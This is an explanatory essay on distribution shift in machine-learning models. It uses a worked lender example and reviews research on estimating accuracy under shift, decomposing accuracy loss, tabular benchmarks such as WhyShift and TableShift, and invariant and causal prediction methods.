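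The lender's model has only two levels of confidence, too few for a threshold, but the lender can average them. The model is 70% confident in its predictions for late payers and 75% for everyone else. Its average confidence is 72.0% in the source, which equals its actual accuracy there, and 72.8% in the target, where its actual accuracy is 67.2%. Importance weighting gave the same wrong estimate because both methods apply the old default rates to the new applicants.

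Garg and colleagues prove that the source distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) in the target. They illustrate this with data that fit both covariate shift and label shift but imply a different error under each. The lender would also get a different estimate under each assumption, and both would be wrong because neither assumption holds. Under covariate shift, the lender would estimate that the old rule is right 72.8% of the time. Under label shift, the lender would reason that 81% of defaulters and 37.5% of other borrowers have paid late. A late-payment share of 44% would then mean that 15% will default and that the old rule is right 65.2% of the time.

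Some later methods measure how far the new inputs lie from the old ones, and others check how often several models agree (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods rely only on the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased after a shift. It adds guidance from a separate foundation model, a large model with broad training. This is promising for photographs, where a second model can often recognise what the first one missed. It is unlikely to help the lender, since nothing in an application form shows that late payers have become safer.

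Leest and colleagues tested how much the choice of assumption matters, using a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. They simulated a change in the users by including more people with low activity, and a fault in the data by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, as happens when a database join fails. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1.

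| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The failed join violates the covariate-shift assumption behind importance weighting, because many users recorded as having zero activity are active. The optimal-transport method pairs new users with old ones and keeps the old labels, so it suits a fault in the records but not a change in the users. When both occurred, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

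Leest and colleagues propose logging which joins failed and then reproducing those failures in old data with known labels. This method relies on knowing what went wrong instead of on an assumption about P(Y|X), but it works only for faults that appear in the logs.

### Changing one part at a time

With labelled cases from both populations, the lender can work out how much of its lost accuracy comes from the change in the mix of applicants and how much from the change in default rates. It pairs each population's mix of applicants with each population's default rates and computes the accuracy of its old rule for every combination.

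| | Source default rates | Target default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Source applicants | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Target applicants | 72.8% | 67.2% |

Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 67.2%. If the lender changes P(X) first in the calculation, the new mix of applicants adds 0.8 points and the new default rates then subtract 5.6. If it changes P(Y|X) first, the new default rates subtract 12.3 points and the new mix then adds 7.5. Both orders give the same total fall of 4.8 points.

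The accuracy gained from having fewer late payers depends on how accurate the rule is for each group. At the old default rates, the rule is correct for 70% of late payers and 75% of other applicants, so moving 16% of applicants out of the late-payer group raises accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. At the new rates, the rule is correct for 41% and 88%, and the same move raises accuracy by about 7.5 points.

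One option is to average over the possible orders, which gives +4.2 points for P(X) and −9.0 for P(Y|X). These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player receives the average of what they add over all the orders in which they could join. The rule treats players symmetrically and its shares always add up to the total. These are reasons to adopt it as a convention, but nothing in the loan data makes −9.0 more correct than −5.6 or −12.3.

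The best order can depend on the purpose of the analysis. The −5.6 is the effect of the new default rates on the lender's current applicants, and the −12.3 is the effect they would have had on its old applicants. A lender deciding whether to update its model will mostly care about the −5.6. In this example, though, a single event changed both parts. A change in the mix of industries would not have produced the populations that the 72.8% and the 59.7% describe, so neither figure forecasts what would happen if the lender reversed only one part of the shift.

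### Comparing performance on shared inputs

Swapping default rates between populations requires support overlap. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, which Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky named DISDE, therefore compares P(Y|X) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. It gives each input x a weight proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

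where p and q are its source and target probabilities. The result is small if either probability is small. In practice, the steps are as follows.

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers from each population, a late payer has a 42% chance of coming from the target and anyone else a 58% chance.
2. Weight each source case by its probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its probability of coming from the source. Both samples then contain 52% late payers.
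3. Compute the model's accuracy in each weighted sample. For the lender, it is 72.4% with source outcomes and 63.4% with target outcomes.
4. Subtract along the sequence 72.0%, 72.4%, 63.4%, 67.2%.

Moving from source applicants to the shared mix adds 0.4 points, changing the default rates takes away 9.0, and moving on to the target applicants adds 3.8. The middle figure nearly equals the Shapley value because Shapley averaging amounts to comparing default rates on an equal blend of the two populations, which, like the shared mix, contains 52% late payers. The two methods' results can differ much more when the populations barely overlap. DISDE then attributes poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to P(X), although nobody can tell whether the source relationship would have held for those inputs.

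In the earlier West Virginia example, the model predicts who is employed, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributes 6.3 points of the fall to P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1. The two P(X) terms account for 0.8 and 1.4 points, and the smaller is hard to distinguish from zero. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. As a check, Cai and her co-authors trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everybody. DISDE correctly attributed almost nothing to P(Y|X) and 17.2 points to inputs that were rare or missing in training.

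They also applied it to satellite images, using a network's internal features in place of X. A network trained in the ordinary way lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, nearly all because the distribution of the features had changed. A domain-adversarial network (DANN) lost only 1.7 points for that reason, but it lost another 5.3 because the relationship between its features and the labels differed between the earlier and later images, so the total loss hardly changed.

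### Finding where the relationship changed

An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. The new default rates lower the lender's overall accuracy by 5.6 points, but accuracy falls by 29 points among late payers and rises by 13 among everyone else. To find such groups, one could fit a separate model to each population and subtract one model's predictions from the other's. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that this is difficult with few target labels, and instead looks for a small set of inputs that accounts for the difference.

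*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) turns the search for subgroups that lose accuracy into a series of hypothesis tests called SHIFT. The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the largest loss of accuracy to tolerate. SHIFT then splits the labelled data in two. On one part, it estimates the model's expected error at each input under the source and the target relationship, and marks the inputs where the increase exceeds the tolerance. On the other part, it tests whether the increase in the marked subgroup exceeds the tolerance, correcting for errors in the estimates. The test needs separate data because some subgroup will look bad by chance in any sample. SHIFT also tests for subgroups that lose accuracy because of a change in P(X), using a similar method.

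If either test finds a subgroup, SHIFT then tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the loss. It flags a set of variables when this second test *fails* to reject that explanation. A small sample can therefore leave many explanations unrejected, and someone who knows the data still has to judge them.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that SHIFT identified as affected by concept shift, which made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data. Follow-up tests suggested that the shift involved demographic variables. The original model had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it) of 69.2%. Retraining it for everybody raised the AUC to 73.0%, while updating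 it only for that subgroup and those variables raised it to 74.8%. The confidence intervals for these two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted one is uncertain.

The test can also miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population and a concept shift confined to extreme values of one input, SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of runs. Two general-purpose tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

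In a second case, a model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup that SHIFT linked to a change in P(X). The number of emergency-department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and concept shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable's meaning had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

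## How common each shift is in real data

A change in P(Y|X) accounted for most of the accuracy that the employment model lost between West Virginia and Maryland, but one pair of states cannot show how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to decompose the loss for many pairs of populations, which they have done mainly for tabular data such as census returns. Even for tabular data the evidence is limited, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that most research on distribution shift still concerns images and text.

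### Tables of records

The best-known count comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which assembled a testbed called WhyShift from five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and record whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two record whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took more than half an hour. In most cases the source data come from one state or city and the target data from others.

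For each pair, they tuned an XGBoost model (a widely used method that combines many decision trees) on the source, applied it to the target, and used DISDE to divide the lost accuracy. They chose these seven pairs to illustrate the range.

| Outcome | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
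| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last pair is artificial. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source but only 20% of the target from younger Californians, to change P(X) without changing the local economy. DISDE attributed none of the loss to P(Y|X), which is some evidence that it does not attribute every loss to concept shift. Among the natural shifts, a change in P(X) was the main cause only in the comparison between years.

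Their headline figure is that a change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and for over 60% of it in 70.2% of them. Concept shift was therefore usually the larger part, though often not by much. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, and the number of pairs is also unclear. The paper gives it as 169, but that is the number of all possible targets in the six natural settings, and accuracy fell by only 6.4 points in at least one of them (New York in 2017). No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%. The smallest group that fits both percentages has 47 pairs, of which 41 would have passed the 50% threshold and 33 the 60% threshold. The percentages may therefore be based on far fewer than 169 pairs.

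Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these shifts, and they tested this on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. The relationship between the inputs and income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the team added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California rose only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so a developer who chose inputs by how much they improved accuracy there would have had little reason to include this one. Adding English proficiency also made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

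Concept shift seems to be less common between demographic groups in the same data. Liu and colleagues took several datasets often used to study such groups, trained a model on the largest group (white men, for example) and applied it to the smallest (non-white women). The model's error was only slightly higher than that of the best model fitted to the smallest group. Models trained in one state and used in another often did much worse. This makes sense if the important hidden variables are things that people in the same place share, such as wages, prices and local rules.

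### A benchmark where the base rate predicts the loss

Results from TableShift, another testbed, seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, health, public policy and voting. They divided each dataset by an attribute such as region, school or type of insurance, trained 19 kinds of model on some of the groups, and tested them on the others.

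For the best standard tree-based model, the loss ranged from 1.25 points (predicting income in a new region) to 34.5 points (predicting whether pupils at a new school will answer their next question correctly), with a median of 5.1 points. In a task similar to the lender's, a model that predicted whether people would repay a home-equity credit line lost 22.6 points on borrowers whom an outside agency had placed at a different level of risk.

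Gardner and colleagues then looked for what predicted the size of the loss. The change in P(Y) predicted it fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7. Their measures of the change in P(X) and in P(Y|X) had no clear relationship to it.

Concept shift could still be important, because it can change P(Y). When the shrinking industries lose most of their workers, the lender's overall default rate falls from 52% to 25%, mostly because default rates change among applicants with the same record. TableShift would count this as a large change in the labels, since Gardner and colleagues say they use "label shift" loosely, for any change in P(Y). A few tasks may also account for much of the correlation, since the four with the largest changes in P(Y) also have the four largest losses.

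Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift accounts for much of the loss that changes in P(Y) don't explain, because changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in P(X). I don't think this supports the suggestion, because a model computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so they will tend to follow P(X) whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. Gardner and colleagues also say that nearly all real shifts mix changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) in unknown proportions.

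Results from the two testbeds also seem to conflict on whether a model that does better in the source will do better in the target. In TableShift, source and target accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. In WhyShift, source accuracy explains 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the artificial age shift, but only 19% for California to Puerto Rico and 4% for California to Oregon. This is at least partly because TableShift pools its 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in the source is often fairly easy in the target too. The WhyShift figures compare different models on the *same* pair of populations, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Source accuracy was a poor guide to that choice where concept shift was strong.

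### Later work on tables

In August 2025 the WhyShift team revised its paper and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues). The new version covers eight datasets and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. But it has 172 pairs of populations, up from 169, so it looks more like an extension of the same evidence than an independent replication. The paper also reports that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

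More pairs would not necessarily help. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 7,650 pairs, but these come from pairing the same 51 states and territories on three census tasks. If Puerto Rico's economy is unusual, that alone affects 100 pairs in each task.

TabPFN v2 is a newer kind of model, a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, a separate group (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on tasks from WhyShift and TableShift, among others. They recommend it for small, balanced datasets under covariate shift, but found that it got substantially worse under concept shift and that tree-based models were still the best general choice. Because the tasks come from the existing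 testbeds, the results are little evidence of how common each shift is elsewhere.

### What the percentages count

Both testbeds selected cases in which models lost accuracy. Gardner and colleagues admitted a dataset to TableShift only if well-tuned standard models did significantly worse on the new groups, and the WhyShift percentages cover only falls of more than 8 points. The 87.2% therefore measures how often concept shift is the larger cause when a model of this kind loses a lot of accuracy in a new place. It does not measure the probability that P(Y|X) will change when a model moves. The two income tasks show how much the choice of target region matters, as accuracy falls by 1.25 points in TableShift's new region and by 10.3 points in the move to Puerto Rico.

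Selecting cases by accuracy loss can also leave out serious concept shifts. The default rate among late payers fell by 29 points, but WhyShift would not have counted the lender's case because the old rule loses only 4.8 points of accuracy. Having fewer late payers offsets nearly half of the accuracy loss caused by the concept shift.

DISDE also attributes errors on unfamiliar inputs to a shift in P(X), even if the relationship between X and Y is different there. Both effects make concept shift look rarer than it is, whereas choosing places with large losses may make it look more common. I don't know of any way to work out the net effect from the published figures.

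A measured concept shift may reflect a missing variable, a changed mechanism or a changed way of labelling. The English-proficiency result is good evidence for a missing variable in Puerto Rico. In the taxi data, all of the performance loss between New York and Bogotá comes from a change in P(Y|X), but the cause could be unrecorded traffic or a difference in how the two road networks work. If California and Oregon applied different rules for calling an accident severe, a model could lose accuracy even if the accidents were identical.

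*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* found that changing how a model uses a few inputs often recovers most of the performance it loses under shift on real tabular data. A missing variable related to those inputs could explain this, but so could errors in measuring them. The paper leaves distinguishing changed labels from changed measurements to future work.

### Images

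In most image datasets, a person labels each picture by looking at it. A hidden variable such as the camera, the weather or the country can then affect the label only through the picture, so a change in that variable produces covariate shift. Liu et al. and Zeng et al. both cite consistent human labelling as the reason to expect mostly covariate shift in images and concept shift in tables.

I think the argument is right for ordinary object recognition, but the image benchmarks are weak evidence for it because their designers mostly create the shifts by altering the pictures. Yu and colleagues list the usual methods as changing the artistic style, background or camera location, or adding corruption. Most of the datasets vary only one of these. A drawing of a horse is still labelled "horse", so a count over such datasets would find covariate shift nearly everywhere, regardless of how common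 it is in practice.

A network can also create its own concept shift by relying on only part of the picture. Suppose that 95% of the birds photographed over water are waterbirds in the source data, but only 50% are in the target data. The whole picture still shows which kind of bird it is, so P(Y|X) has not changed. But for a network that has learned to rely on the background, it has in effect changed, because the chance of a waterbird given a water background has fallen from 95% to 50%. The network has the same problem as the lender that does not record industry, except that the missing information is in the network's inputs, so better training might get the network to use it.

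The argument for covariate shift fails when the label depends on things the image does not show. Yu and colleagues describe PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting an index of household wealth from an image. An image of a village does not show savings or debts, so two villages that look the same may differ in both. X therefore leaves out causes of Y, as it does in most tabular datasets.

The assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same also fails when annotators follow different rules. If one team of moderators counts a sarcastic insult as toxic and another does not, the same comment gets different labels, so P(Y|X) differs between the teams' data. Labels for photographs can differ in the same way when the categories require judgement.

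Models that read medical images can fail when the prevalence of a disease changes, as with the medical test earlier. If pneumonia is more common on a hospital ward than in a clinic, the same faint shadow on a chest X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia on the ward. Whether this is a concept shift depends on what the model is supposed to predict, even for the same set of X-rays. P(Y|X) changes if the label is a diagnosis that doctors confirm by other tests, but stays the same if the label only records whether a shadow is visible.

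### Medicine

Butler and colleagues consider it "more common than not" in healthcare for P(X) and P(Y|X) to change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined changes were the rarer kind. Neither paper gives a count, and WhyShift has no medical records. TableShift has several medical tasks, with losses of 6.3 points for deaths in intensive care, 6.1 for sepsis and 5.9 for readmission to hospital, but Gardner and colleagues did not measure how much of each loss came from each kind of shift.

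The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. Singh and colleagues, for example, studied a readmission model for which two hospitals extracted the number of emergency visits differently, and no column in the data recorded the method.

A hospital's diagnostic policy can do the same on a larger scale. Butler and colleagues mention a classic example from oncology, the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages without changing anybody's health. In an invented example, a hospital has 50 early-stage and 50 late-stage cancer patients, and a model predicts survival from the stage. If 45 of the early-stage patients and 20 of the late-stage patients survive, the model learns survival rates of 90% and 40%.

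The hospital then buys a better scanner, which shows that the cancer has spread in 10 patients whom the hospital would previously have classed as early-stage. Six of these 10 survive.

| Recorded stage | Survival, old scanner | Survival, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 45 of 50 (90%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Late | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| All patients | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The survival rate has risen at both stages, but the same people survive. The 10 patients had worse prospects than the rest of the early group and better prospects than the late group, so moving them raised both averages. The old model now predicts 60 survivors instead of 65. If the records do not include which scanner the hospital used, a developer could easily conclude that treatment had improved.

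Subtler differences in measurement also matter. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used on self-reported figures. If patients tend to understate their weight, those who report an index of 29 are on average heavier than those measured at 29, so they have a higher risk of disease at the same recorded value.

### Repeated experiments

In scientific replications, different teams try to run the same experiment in the same way. Each team randomly assigns participants to a treatment and measures the same outcome, which removes many of the differences in definition and recording that complicate the medical cases. The results still often differ. In one large psychology project, the organisers judged only 39 of 100 replications successful.

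When a replication finds a different effect from the original study, researchers often attribute this to differences in the participants, such as the second sample being older or having more women. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested this explanation on several behavioural experiments. They reweighted the participants in each replication to match the recorded characteristics of the original sample, and measured how much closer the two estimated effects became. They then reweighted again to match mediators, which are variables through which the treatment may act. They also allowed for chance and for journals' tendency to publish unusually large effects. Any remaining difference had to come from something unrecorded.

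Recorded characteristics and mediators usually explained little. Estimates from some experiments were too noisy to support any conclusion, while others gave strong evidence that unrecorded factors mattered. The method needs support overlap, so it can't adjust for country when the two experiments took place in different countries. Any effect of country is then counted as unexplained.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined the question on a larger scale, using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The studies come from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other to construct a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result. If covariate shift were the only shift between sites, about 95% of these intervals would contain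 the actual result, but noticeably fewer did, with or without reweighting. They also cite Lu and colleagues' work on welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

So far this agrees with the evidence from tables. But the 2024 study also found that the size of the covariate shift helps to predict the size of the unexplained shift. To compare the two, it puts both on a standard scale:

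- The covariate shift is the typical difference between the sites in the average of a recorded characteristic, in standard deviations of that characteristic.
- The conditional shift is the difference that remains in the result after reweighting, divided by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics do not explain.

On this scale the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. Covariate shift can be larger and yet explain so little of the discrepancy between sites because a characteristic can differ a lot between them without having much to do with the effect. If participants at one site are half a standard deviation older, but the treatment works equally well at all ages, age contributes nothing to the discrepancy. A much smaller difference in an unrecorded characteristic could account for all of it.

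### Why one shift might predict the other

The study explains the pattern with a model of random shifts. The model sorts people into a very large number of small groups by all their traits, recorded and unrecorded, then makes each group slightly more or less common at random. No trait is special, so the average of every trait moves by about the same amount on the standard scale. The experiment's result moves less because part of its variation comes from the random assignment to treatment, which is the same everywhere. For example, if people's traits account for a quarter of the outcome variance that the recorded characteristics leave unexplained, a typical conditional shift will be half the size of a typical covariate shift, ignoring sampling noise.

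In practice, an analyst can therefore compute the covariate shift from the new site's participants, assume that the conditional shift is no larger, and widen the prediction interval by that much. In the two projects, these intervals contained the actual result about as often as they should. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible conditional shift were also reliable but much wider, even though Jin and her co-authors had used the actual results to decide how large a shift to allow for.

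The worst-case theorems are still true, since they only require that a bad case exists. In one such case, people with odd incomes all repay and people with even incomes might all default. Nobody expects to meet a population like that, and the replication data suggest that real shifts, at least between similar sites, are far milder than the worst ones the theorems allow. That is a reason to accept an extra assumption about the size of the conditional shift. But unlabelled inputs cannot confirm the assumption in a new case, because the lender sees the same covariate shift whether the default rates have stayed the same (world A) or changed (world B).

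In world B the assumption is false. The share of late payers falls from 60% to 44%, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations. With the old default rates, the new mix of applicants would have an overall default rate of 44.8%, but the actual rate is 24.8%. This 20-point difference is 0.45 standard deviations of the unexplained part of the outcome, so the conditional shift is larger than the covariate shift. The method would give the lender an interval from 30% to 59%, which does not contain the true rate.

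One would expect this from the model of random shifts. The lender's applicants changed through a single cause rather than many small, independent accidents. The decline of certain industries removed a large group of people who were all unusually likely to default. Jin and her co-authors restrict their claim to settings like the replication projects, where every site tries to follow the same procedure. They say it may not hold when, for example, recruitment changes from university students to middle-aged participants. Many of the shifts in WhyShift seem closer to that case. Moving from California to Puerto Rico changes language, wages and the job market at once, and nobody was trying to keep them the same.

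## Predictors built on invariant or causal relationships

If the lender has loans with known outcomes from several regions instead of one, it can see which relationships differ between regions and build its model only on the stable ones. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relationship to Y is the same in every environment (here, every region).

Direct causes are the natural candidates for invariant predictors. If the lender records everything that directly affects default, and the regions differ only in how common those causes are, then the default rate given the causes is the same everywhere. The lender that recorded industry was in this position, so it faced only covariate shift when some industries shrank.

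### Searching for a stable set of inputs

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It tests, for every subset of the recorded inputs, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. The full set of direct causes should pass, so an input missing from some passing subset may not be a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the probability that all the kept inputs are direct causes is at least 95%.

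Suppose the lender has data from two regions. Half of applicants in region A work in shrinking industries, compared with 10% in region B. If the lender records industry, it has four subsets to test.

| Inputs used | Default rates in A | Default rates in B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 25% | No |
| Late payment | 70% and 25% | 41% and 12% | No |
| Industry | 86% and 18% | 86% and 18% | Yes |
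| Both | 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% | 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% | Yes |

Industry is the only input in both stable subsets, so the procedure keeps industry and drops late payment, even though late payment raises the risk of default in this example. The two regions do not differ in a way that would reveal this effect. If a third region sent payment reminders, so that only 10% of people outside the shrinking industries paid late, their default rate would fall from 18% to 12%. Industry alone would then fail the test, and the procedure would keep both inputs. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues make the general point that causal regression is too conservative when environments are not diverse enough.

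A lender that does not record industry has only the first two rows, and neither is stable, so the procedure returns nothing. That result is correct and a useful warning, but the lender still has to decide whom to lend to.

The procedure could also give the lender a wrong answer. If half the applicants in both training regions worked in shrinking industries, late payment would pass the test, and the lender would learn of the hidden variable only after it started lending in a region with a different mix. The procedure's guarantee assumes that there is no hidden confounder and that the environments do not change how Y responds to its causes. Passing the test in the training regions supports those assumptions only for the kinds of differences that exist between those regions.

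### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to learn stable features instead of selecting them. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. IRM chooses them to

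minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e. Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on all the environments together. The constraint forces Φ to discard any feature whose best weight differs between environments.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) demonstrates its method on coloured digits. The classifier must predict whether a digit is below five, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relies on colour because it predicts the label better than shape does in training. IRM's constraint rules out colour because the best way to predict the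 label from colour differs between the two training environments.

The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means finding the best classifier in each environment at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. For a predictor f, their practical version minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(s·f) at s = 1)²].

The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment. The weight λ determines how much accuracy the method gives up to bring the slope close to zero.

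IRM can work despite hidden variables as long as *some* representation of the inputs has a stable relationship to Y. The lender that doesn't observe industry has no such representation, so the constraint in its original form has no solution. If the lender keeps the distinction between late payers and others, the right forecasts differ between regions A and B, and if it discards the distinction, the overall default rates still differ, at 52% and 25%.

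With squared error, exactly two pairs of forecasts bring the penalty to zero in both regions, and neither is useful. One is 0% for everybody. The other is about −1% for late payers, which is not a possible probability, and 6% for everyone else. This second pair ranks late payers as safer, although they default more often in both regions. With a moderate λ, the lender would get something between these pairs and the ordinary forecasts.

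### Anchor regression

Dominik Rothenhäusler, Nicolai Meinshausen and colleagues published a method in 2021 that gives up on strict invariance and asks how much of it is worth having. Anchor regression needs a recorded variable, the anchor, that influences the rest of the system but is not influenced by it. Region can serve as one. If r = Y − bX is the error of a linear forecast, the method chooses the slope b that minimises

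(average squared variation of r within regions) + k × (average squared regional mean of r).

At k = 1 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger k penalises forecasts more heavily for being systematically too high in some regions and too low in others. If the anchor affects Y only through X, the slope approaches the true causal effect as k grows, because the anchor then acts as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in X unrelated to the confounder.

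The earlier linear example shows what happens when the anchor does not behave so well. There Y = X − 3U + ε and X = U + W, so the true effect of X is 1. U varies within each region with a variance of 0.25, and the regional means of U have a variance of 0.75. The anchor regression slope is

b = (0.5 − 1.5k) / (1.25 + 0.75k).

At k = 0 this gives 0.4, the slope within each region, and at k = 1 it gives −0.5, the pooled slope. As k grows, it approaches −2, which is further from the true effect than either. The limit is −2 because a region where U is one unit higher has an X one unit higher and a Y two units lower. With a slope of −2, the average error is therefore the same in every region, however extreme.

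The next table gives the expected squared error of each slope in a new region, excluding the noise ε, which no slope can predict. In the middle column, the hidden variable U averages 3 in the new region instead of 0. In the last column, U is unchanged, but W, the part of X unrelated to U, averages 3.

| Slope | No shift | Mean of U moves by 3 | Mean of W moves by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true effect) | 2.3 | 83.3 | 2.3 |
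| 0.4 (within regions) | 1.8 | 53.6 | 5.0 |
| −0.5 (ordinary pooled regression) | 2.8 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| −1.4 (anchor regression, k = 5) | 5.9 | 9.1 | 57.7 |
| −2 (anchor regression, very large k) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 90.0 |

The true causal slope is the best of the five when something moves X directly. It is the worst when the hidden confounder moves, because the confounder changes Y through a path that the causal slope ignores. Bellot and van der Schaar remark that causal and correlational predictors each do best under some shifts, and the size of the differences here is striking. Using the causal relationship because it is stable is good advice only if the inputs are what will change.

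Anchor regression protects against an explicitly defined set of shifts. It allows for hidden confounders, even ones that the anchor affects. k = 5 is the best choice if the variance of the regional means is five times as large in the target as in the training data. But the protection covers only larger differences of the kind already present among the training regions. The last column describes a kind that was absent from them, and there a larger k makes the predictions worse.

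### A subspace that the confounder does not touch

All three methods use labelled data from several environments. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues have labels from only one environment, plus unlabelled inputs from the target, which is the lender's usual situation. Theorists have shown that no method can succeed in this setting without further assumptions. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues assume that the hidden confounder affects the inputs only along certain directions, and that variation in the other directions comes from sources that are the same in both environments.

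Under that assumption the target inputs do carry the missing information. If only the confounder changes, the directions in which the inputs become more or less spread out are the ones it affects. The method looks for a small set of directions V (combinations of the original inputs) and coefficients α on them that minimise

source error + ρ‖α‖² + (η/2) ‖Vᵀ(Σ_T − Σ_S)V‖².

Σ_S and Σ_T are the matrices E[XXᵀ] in source and target, which measure how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The middle term keeps the coefficients small. The last term is large if the chosen directions include ones where the two matrices differ. When η is very large, the method uses only directions whose spread has not changed. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that the best coefficients on the subspace of unchanged directions are the same in both environments, however strong the confounding.

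The predictor loses whatever the discarded directions could have predicted. In the linear example, X is the only input and the confounder affects it, so discarding it would leave no inputs. Suppose the lender also has an input that the confounder does not affect, and that the second moment of U falls from 1 in the source to 0.25 in the target, which moves the best slope on X from −0.5 to 0.4 as before. Dropping X raises the squared error in the source by 0.5. In the target, dropping X leaves the error 0.2 above the best possible, whereas keeping the old slope would leave it 1.01 above.

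Dharmakeerthi and colleagues give an exact condition for when dropping X reduces target error. With a single confounded input, the condition is that the best target slope is closer to zero than to the source slope. In this example, that happens when the second moment of U falls below about 0.71. If the second moment rises, dropping X never helps, because the best slope becomes more negative and the source slope at least has the right sign. Their theorems about the learned subspace mainly concern targets with more variation than the source, which they call the interesting case, but in this example dropping X makes predictions worse for those targets. The theorems bound the gap between target error and source error, and a method can have a small gap because it does badly in both.

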